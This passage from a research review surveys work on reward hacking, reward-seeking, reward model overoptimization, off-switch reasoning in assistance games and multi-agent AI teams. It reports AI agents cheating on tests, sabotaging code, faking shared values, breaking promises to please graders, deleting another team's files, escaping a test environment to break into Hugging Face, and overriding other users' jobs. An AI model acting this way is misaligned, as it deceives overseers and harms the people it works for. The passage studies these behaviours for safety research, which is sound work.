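One remedy is to keep some tests hidden from the model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which cheating was easy and compared ways of detecting it. An AI judge that read the agents' work detected clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. This is probably because a genuine attempt with a bug also fails hidden tests, so failure alone doesn't reveal cheating. Hidden tests may still be useful in training, where developers can use them to withhold reward from programs that pass only the visible tests.

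Developers can also have an automated monitor look for cheating during training and lower the reward when it finds any. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

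### From cheating on code to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, investigates whether cheating on coding tests has effects on a model beyond inflating its scores. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through further training on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they could be cheated in these ways.

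The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, pretended to share its developers' values, and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

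The researchers then changed the instructions to present cheating as acceptable during training. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text what sort of person cheats, so rewarding forbidden cheating may strengthen that whole character. Permitted cheating is more like bluffing in poker, which is little evidence of how honest a player is elsewhere.

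So the same reward for the same behaviour had different effects depending on whether the instructions permitted the behaviour. What the model learned from the fixed check depended partly on a social standard that the check didn't measure.

How far this applies to other models is uncertain. In 2026, other researchers repeated the experiment with four open models, which often learned to cheat. But misconduct elsewhere rose inconsistently, and most of the increase came from a few of the tests. Presenting cheating as acceptable also gave less clear protection. In a trial with one small model, the highest rates of misconduct on two tests came from runs whose instructions presented cheating this way. These researchers didn't have Anthropic's training methods or its model, so the difference could have many causes. I think Anthropic's study shows that cheating can lead to serious misconduct, but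 not how often it will.

### How often current agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated while working as agents. Each model's figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table also uses figures from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

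| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Capable models don't inevitably cheat often. But the tracker tests finished models, whose developers used different data, rewards and safeguards. A low cheating rate could mean that training contained few loopholes, that the developer corrected the cheating afterwards, or that the model recognized the tests. To find out what automatic checks contribute, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in their rewards and run both through the scenarios.

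Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is bad work, but it has little to do with fooling a test.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can still notice that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days'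 work and a single task, but Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with flaws in its scoring.

Cheating rates also depend on the choice of tasks. On a wider set of tasks that peralice's team is developing, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same rate. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability tests, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol came from different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem.

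Instructions can make a test suite look like the real goal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six leading models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Some may have taken the instruction literally. A person told the same thing might also stop once the tests passed, though most programmers would know that the customer wanted working software.

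### When a fixed signal keeps working

A check that judges most attempts correctly can still teach a model to cheat, because training favors whatever scores best. Suppose a trick fools the tests 40 percent of the time. On easy problems, where honest attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, honest attempts score higher on average. On hard problems, where they succeed 5 percent of the time, the trick's average score is eight times as high. Guo and colleagues consider hard problems essential for this kind of training, so a developer will probably use some problems on which cheating scores higher than honest work.

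A better model solves more problems honestly, but it may also find more tricks for passing the checks. Sweetness became a less reliable sign of sugar when chemists invented sweeteners, and in AI training the model that earns the reward can find such a substitute itself. A check that was adequate for last year's model may therefore fail this year on the same tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to think more about loopholes as models get better at solving problems and have more chances to learn tricks in training.

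Developers can make tampering much harder by running the check on a separate machine that the model can't reach, but they need to be right about what it can reach. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Securing a check doesn't help with behaviour the check leaves out. A program can measure how much storage an agent has freed, and a developer can add a rule against deleting files that other teams are using. But the agent might then slow down everyone's work or move private data somewhere public, and nobody can list every side effect in advance. Writing a proof has far fewer side effects, which is largely why a fixed check suits it well.

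Fixed signals are therefore a good choice for proofs, and for calculations where a wrong method is unlikely to give the right answer. For code, they work to the extent that the tests cover what the program must do and the model can't tamper with them. When an agent has access to other people's files, passing the check is weak evidence that the files' owners would approve of how it did the job. A model can also learn to pursue the score itself, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking, whether the score comes from a program or a judge.

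## Learned judges: frozen, retrained, or left uncertain

No program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone or whether a summary is fair, so developers still use reward models for tasks like these. The people whose comparisons trained the reward model may later tire of long answers, or notice that a phrase they once liked now turns up everywhere. Unless the developer retrains the model, it will keep giving the same cues the same scores. Once frozen, it is therefore a fixed proxy like the sweet receptor, though it responds to far subtler cues.

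But as training changes the model, it starts to write answers unlike any that people compared, so the frozen reward model has to extrapolate.

### How far a model can push a frozen judge

Training against a frozen reward model almost always raises the score that model gives, but the ratings people would give the answers improve only for a while and then often get worse, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this effect, called overoptimization, develops.

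Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because getting people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. They treated this model's score as an answer's true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained new reward models, most of them much smaller, on 90,000 of those labels, and then optimized a language model against the new reward models. As the optimization went on, they could track both the new models' scores and the original model's score.

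The simpler of their two methods is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They measured the strength of the selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is zero when the two give the same answers equally often, and grows as answers that used to be rare become common. For best-of-n selection it is

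KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so picking the best of 16 answers gives 1.8 and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality follows the curve

quality = d(α − βd)

where the starting model has a quality of zero, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It is back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10. At that point the selected answers are no better than the starting model's, although they score far higher with the reward model.

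Those values of α and β are round numbers chosen for illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion answers per question, and the largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of the larger experiment well. For reinforcement learning, their second method, quality follows d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

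Gao and colleagues connect α and β to two kinds of error in the reward model. The first is random noise. If noise varies as much from answer to answer as real quality does, about half of any gain in score is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score suggests. The second kind of error comes from extrapolation. If longer answers were always better among those the reward model learned from, it may score a rambling answer above a good short one, and training will then produce more and more rambling. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind explain most of the fall in quality.

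Larger reward models had a lower β, and more comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 hardly helped. Halving β to 0.05 in the example above would move the peak to d = 10 and double its height. The size of the language model mattered less than we might expect, since a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose.

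Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Overoptimization can therefore occur with a fixed set of comparisons and no separate judge.

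How much could a developer gain from a larger set? According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the attainable quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may move from its start, measured by KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If the comparisons are the limit, letting the model move further brings nothing. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises attainable quality by only about 41 percent. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters very closely, though once again a larger reward model took the place of people.

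### Retraining the judge

If the trouble comes from answers the reward model has never seen, the obvious remedy is to collect judgements of the new answers and train it again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, final quality should rise by

β × d × log k

A second stage adds a gain of 0.69βd, a third adds 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd, so each round of retraining brings less than the one before. Retraining corrects only the extrapolation errors, not the noise that α reflects.

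Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds with a small language model. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against that smaller model.

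The small reward model's scores came closer to the large one's with every round, and the language model's true quality improved. In the first round, true quality collapsed to below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but retraining kept it above zero at the same distance in the fourth round. Most of the improvement came early, and gains levelled off after three rounds for most versions of the procedure. A little overoptimization remained in every version after four rounds.

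The results depended heavily on how each round was run. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far took more computation and was hardly better than using the newest one alone, although combining reward models helped more when they were larger. The safest choice was to restart from the original language model each round. When training instead continued from the latest version, the model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had improved.

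So a better judge can't always undo what a worse one has taught. Going back to the original model avoids the problem but throws away whatever the model had learned in earlier rounds. (The agreement with the predicted pattern of shrinking gains is also looser than it looks, because the formula assumes that each stage continues from the last, and the most successful version started afresh.)

A more basic limit on the comparison with prestige is that the large reward model's standard never changed. Wolf and colleagues showed that repeated retraining helps a small judge catch up with a fixed target, which is different from following people who revise what they want. The best design might even do badly at that, because if people changed their minds just before the fourth round, three quarters of the pooled comparisons would reflect the old standard. Using only the latest comparisons would follow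 the change faster, but the judge would have a quarter as much data to learn from. A developer has to choose between these without knowing whether a new pattern in the judgements is noise or a real change of taste.

More recent work has changed the judge's task. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation according to its own score, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, so a dramatic report had to look better than another report on the same facts. This reward proved harder to exploit.

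Even so, Rosu and Wang had to include models with nothing to hide, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. When half of the training was devoted to keeping its alarms accurate, the auditor produced slightly better audits than Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. A comparison removes one way of exploiting a judge, but the developer still has to choose cases that would reveal the exploit.

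### Judges who can be misled

Retraining can make a reward model match people's judgments more closely, but it can't correct mistakes in those judgments. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out this problem. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that won the approval of the people watching by learning to look as if it was grasping a ball.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied the same problem in question answering and programming, where the researchers could check whether answers were correct. Ordinary training on a learned reward taught the model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong.

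To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, the researchers also trained a model that was rewarded only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model had not been rewarded for explaining its answers well, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

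A model can therefore win approval with a wrong answer or fail to win it with a right one. Adding an automatic check to a learned judge solves only part of this problem, because people also need to be able to tell that an answer is correct. A check on the final answer gives a model no reason to help them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had a similar fault when it mixed English and Chinese in correct reasoning.

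Unlike a frozen reward model, live judges can find out that they have been fooled and become more careful. But if a rater approves a program and never learns that it crashed the next day, retraining on that rater's judgements will preserve the mistake.

### When the model tries to work out what the judge wants

A model can exploit its judge without knowing that it has one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of such reward hacking in which a program with no concept of reward steered a video game boat in circles to collect it. Meinke uses "reward-seeking" to mean reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion. A reward-seeking model may still behave well. For example, it might notice that it could pass a test by writing the expected answers into its code, but do the work properly because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the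 shortcut.

In such a case, the model's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it wants to please the grader or to do what the user asked. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives by changing what the model believes about its grader. The method works like this:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model.
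2. They train one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. These describe a world in which the automatic grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the other.
3. They train the second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks that don't mention any of this, and compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

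If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences, because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, models tended to attribute it to everyone else too.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which was meant to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed little during training.

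The most striking result came from a test in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time after reading documents that described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after reading documents that described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had also broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the documents about honesty.

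Some transcripts show the same motive openly. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of technical data indicated that the grader would reward an even one. The model decided to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking, but reasoning about the grader appeared in about 30 percent of transcripts on tests designed to bring it out.

It isn't clear how widely this applies. These were unfinished versions of a model from 2025, and the tests covered mainly coding. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model trained with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, which may have had a different kind of training or too little of it. Højmark and colleagues also found that training an open OpenAI model to cheat on tests increased its average shift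 towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests what the model practised matters as well as how long it trained.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Nobody has to reward a trait for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

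change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

Suppose 40 out of 100 answers open with a summary, and these score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.5. If answers multiplied in proportion to their scores, as animals do in proportion to their fitness, the share with summaries would rise from 40 to about 44 percent in one round. This would happen even if the summaries had no effect on the score and only tended to appear in better answers. In the paper's simple simulation, a trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

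Reasoning about the grader could spread in this way, and it is also useful on almost every task. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rewarded attempts, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind can be rewarded at most 100 times. With 100 kinds of task, that limit falls to 10. The habit of working out what the grader rewards could be rewarded all 1,000 times in either case.

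*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test arguments like this one.

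If variety does favour reward-seeking, that is troubling, because varied training is the usual remedy for models that learn the wrong thing. For example, if an agent has learned to run to the coin's usual place, moving the coin around during training should teach it to look for the coin itself. But an agent that is trying to satisfy its grader will look for the coin wherever the grader rewards it for doing so. It earns full reward on every new example, so training has nothing to correct. However, variety should also strengthen other general habits, such as reading instructions carefully, and reward-seeking won't necessarily become stronger than them.

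A reward-seeking model is the closest AI equivalent to a person who strongly wants prestige. It isn't tied to any particular coding style or standard of honesty, and it adapts when told that the judges now admire something else. On the target test, it generalizes extremely well, better than any fixed habit could. But the developer wanted a model that keeps its promises, and the late version of o3 kept them mainly when it believed that promises would count. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model has no target to guide its behavior where nobody is judging.

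### Assistants that stay unsure of the goal

In all these methods, approval is the reward. Researchers have proposed treating it instead as evidence of a person's goal. In an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines formally, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goal, which the assistant must infer from what the person says and does.

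Flattery can increase the reward of a chatbot trained on ratings, because a thumbs-up counts however the chatbot got it. An assistant in an assistance game is rewarded only if the person's goal is met, so tricking the person into approving brings it no reward and no information about that goal.

It can also give the assistant a reason to let people stop it. The usual illustration is an off switch. Suppose an assistant is considering selling its owner's old piano. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the owner wants the piano gone, in which case selling it is worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that the owner would hate to lose it, in which case selling is worth −10. The assistant has three options:

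- Sell the piano without asking. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Switch itself off. The value is 0.
- Announce the plan and let the owner press the switch. The owner stops only the bad sale, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The assistant does best by leaving the owner in control of the switch, because the owner knows something it doesn't. It defers for that reason and has no separate rule about obedience.

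That reason weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Let p be the assistant's confidence that the sale is good, and let e be the chance that the owner makes the wrong choice, whether by blocking a good sale or by allowing a bad one. Then

selling without asking: 20p − 10

letting the owner decide: 10p − 10e

Letting the owner decide is better only while p, the assistant's confidence in its plan, is less than 1 − e, the probability that the owner judges correctly. If the owner is right 90 percent of the time, the assistant defers when it is 70 percent confident but not when it is 95 percent confident.

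A well-informed assistant arguably ought to act in such a case if its confidence is justified, as a good doctor might with a confused patient. But the off switch exists for cases in which the machine is confident and wrong, and a machine that follows the calculation would ignore the switch in those cases too.

Such confidence could come from the assistant's initial assumptions. In an assistance game, the designer lists the possible goals in advance and assigns each a probability. Suppose the list for the piano contains only a wish for money and a wish for space, both of which favour selling. The owner refuses because the piano belonged to a grandmother. Since no goal on the list explains the refusal, the assistant attributes it to the 10 percent chance of a mistake and remains as confident as before. The assistant can't learn a goal to which it gave zero probability, however often the owner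 objects.

A longer list makes this failure less likely but the calculation harder. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400 possible goals. Even if each yes-or-no question ruled out half of the remaining goals, an assistant would need more than 1,300 questions to find the right one, so it has to infer a great deal from watching the person work. *AssistanceZero* combines methods from programs that learned to play games with models of how people behave. Those models can also be wrong, and an assistant that misunderstands how people express their goals will draw the wrong conclusions from what they do.

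Training may also fail to produce the ideal assistant that the theory describes, which keeps track of its uncertainty and acts on it. A network that practises with simulated people might instead learn habits that earned reward with them, much as the agent meant to pursue the coin learned to run to a particular place.

The standard definition also fixes the person's goal at the start of the game, so only the assistant's estimate of it can change. If someone who loved rigorous philosophy last year now prefers gardening, the assistant may conclude that it misread the earlier signs, or average the two preferences. A designer could allow goals to change over time, but would then have to specify how people change their minds and which changes the assistant may cause. Without limits on those changes, the assistant could succeed by making its owner want something easier to provide.

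## AI agents that learn from and with other agents

An assistant that learns from its owner has only one person to understand, whereas someone who wants prestige can learn from the reactions of a whole community. AI agents can also learn from or with others, by watching those that already know a task or by practising with a partner. In most experiments so far, the reward still comes from the task. These experiments therefore test whether learning among other agents produces behaviour that transfers, but not whether a drive for those agents' approval would do so.

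### Watching an expert

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put learners in a small grid world with three identical goal tiles. An agent earned 1 point for the first goal it reached and 1 for each further goal in the right order, but lost 1.5 for a wrong one. It could find the order only by making mistakes and losing points, or by watching an expert in the same grid, which earned nothing for teaching. Agents turned from red to blue as they collected points and back to red after a mistake, so learners could see which agents were doing well.

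Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here. The agents learned to reach one goal and stop, even with an expert nearby, because this kind of algorithm can't learn from another agent's success until the agent earns reward itself. The researchers therefore also trained learners to predict what they would see next, which required predicting the expert's moves. Some of these learners still failed, but most scored higher than the experts. They waited while an expert made the mistakes that lowered its score, then followed it.

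The researchers then moved the learners, without further training, to a four-goal version, a set of four rooms, and a maze, each with new experts. The learners kept their habit of watching an agent that knew the way, and they did much better than agents that had trained alone or learned by pure imitation. In the four-goal version and the maze, they also did better than their original experts, whose habits suited only three goals.

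As training went on, however, one learner came to depend on experts and did worse without them. When it practised alone three quarters of the time, it could still perform both with experts and without them, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. Agents that were not penalized for mistakes never learned to rely on experts, which fits the models in which copying helps only when learning for oneself has drawbacks.

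At DeepMind, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, extended the idea to three-dimensional worlds with hills and obstacles. The expert disappeared for part of the time, so the agent had to remember the route, and the worlds became harder as it improved. The researchers measured how much it learned from the expert as

transmission = ½ × (full − solo) / expert + ½ × (half − solo) / expert

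where "full", "half" and "solo" are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half or never, and "expert" is the expert's own score. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 0.75, and one that also remembers the route gets 1.

The trained agent scored 0.85 on new four-goal tasks in worlds without obstacles. These worlds were larger than any it had trained in, and the expert replayed a human player's movements, which the agent had never seen. Each task had two equally good routes, and in 1,000 trials the agent always took the one the expert had shown. So it was using the demonstration, not just exploring more confidently because the expert was present.

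The agent also copied bad demonstrations. When an expert showed a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had gone, even though it lost a point for each wrong goal. A critical learner would have stopped copying at that stage. The agent passed the target test if its target was to do what the expert did, but it failed the function test because its designers wanted it to find the right order. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, and Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with experts that vary in skill and objectives.

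### Conventions that fail with strangers

Agents that practise together can also become too well adapted to each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain the problem with a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they earn a joint reward of 1 point for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

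Two agents that train together will settle on one of the 1-point levers, say the fourth, and earn 1 point every time. Another pair might settle on the seventh. When agents from different pairs meet, they have about a 1 in 9 chance of choosing the same lever, so they average about 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that stands out, and two strangers who both choose it for that reason will earn 0.9 points.

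Other-play trains agents to find that solution. It randomly relabels the interchangeable levers for each agent during training, so a convention of choosing the fourth lever stops working. The agents score 0.1 points lower with their training partners but 0.79 points higher with agents they didn't train with.

They gain this only if the strangers have learned the same way, because agents from ordinary joint training never choose the 0.9 lever. If a share q of the strangers were trained by other-play, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average, and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better when q is above about 11 percent, so how well even a good rule for meeting strangers works depends on which rules the strangers use.

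Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Agents trained in the ordinary way averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

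Adding other-play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32, and adding a further training task as well raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with the best agent from the combined method, compared with 9.15 with a leading agent trained in the ordinary way. The sample was small, but the result suggests that avoiding arbitrary conventions can help an agent work with people it has not trained with.

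Private conventions do less harm in two-player contests such as chess. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that all optimal strategies in such games are interchangeable against an optimal opponent. Cooperation is harder because a strategy that works very well with one partner can be useless with another.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general test. Agents train together in a game world, then play in the same world with agents they have never met. In some of the more than 80 scenarios, the tested agents are a minority and have to pick up the local customs. In others, they are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. Still others fill the world with copies of a single agent, which exposes agents that specialize in one task and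 depend on others for the rest.

Many agents did well with their training partners but badly with strangers. Agents trained on shared rewards often learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them. But in a game where someone had to clean a river before berries would grow, only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random. The strangers they met also usually earned more, although the agents themselves often did worse. A single score would not show both effects.

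### Groups of language models

Language models are trained on text about human conventions, but they can also form new ones. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, a preprint of a 2025 article in *Science Advances*) describes a naming game played by groups of 24 agents. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five turns and didn't know they belonged to a group.

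With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Nobody had told the agents to agree as a group, and each gained only by matching its current partner.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 first chose M 50.8 percent of the time. The bias appeared once they had a history, so testing one agent without any history would have missed it. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third turn, the share choosing M had risen to 56 percent, and successful matches then reinforced the lead.

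The researchers also added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to change the group's convention ranged from 2 percent, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any of these agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. The difficulty of changing a socially defined target can therefore vary widely between groups of models.

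Critics argued that this behaviour can't be distinguished from data leakage: the models may have read about such games in training and reproduced the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. Leakage could explain why the groups reached agreement, but it less naturally explains why M beat Q. A bigger limitation is that all four models are now old and the choice of letter had no consequences outside the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests newer agents on the lever game and numbers the levers randomly for each player, so that "lever 1" can't serve as a ready-made convention.

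### When nobody in the team is responsible

Conventions matter more when agents do real work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

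No program could meet both the 95 percent detection target and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, that brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew that a missed case was fatal, so they had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

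With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But in a second task, which set readership against misinformation in news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So how a model behaved alone, or in a team on another task, was a poor guide to how its team would behave.

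Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it harmed patients, and try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams, and adjusting for these behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence for the explanation in the sepsis task, although the researchers did not vary the behaviours directly. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

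In the sepsis task, neither making every coder personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, who could change any file in the project. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious, while the lead made someone more likely to test the whole program and repair it.

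Agents that work for different people have the further difficulty of not sharing a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

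Agents running on some other models had the opposite fault of cancelling or shrinking other agents' jobs without permission, several times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a higher group score came partly from ignoring what individual users wanted. Each run also started afresh, so an agent that treated others badly did not carry a bad reputation into the next run.

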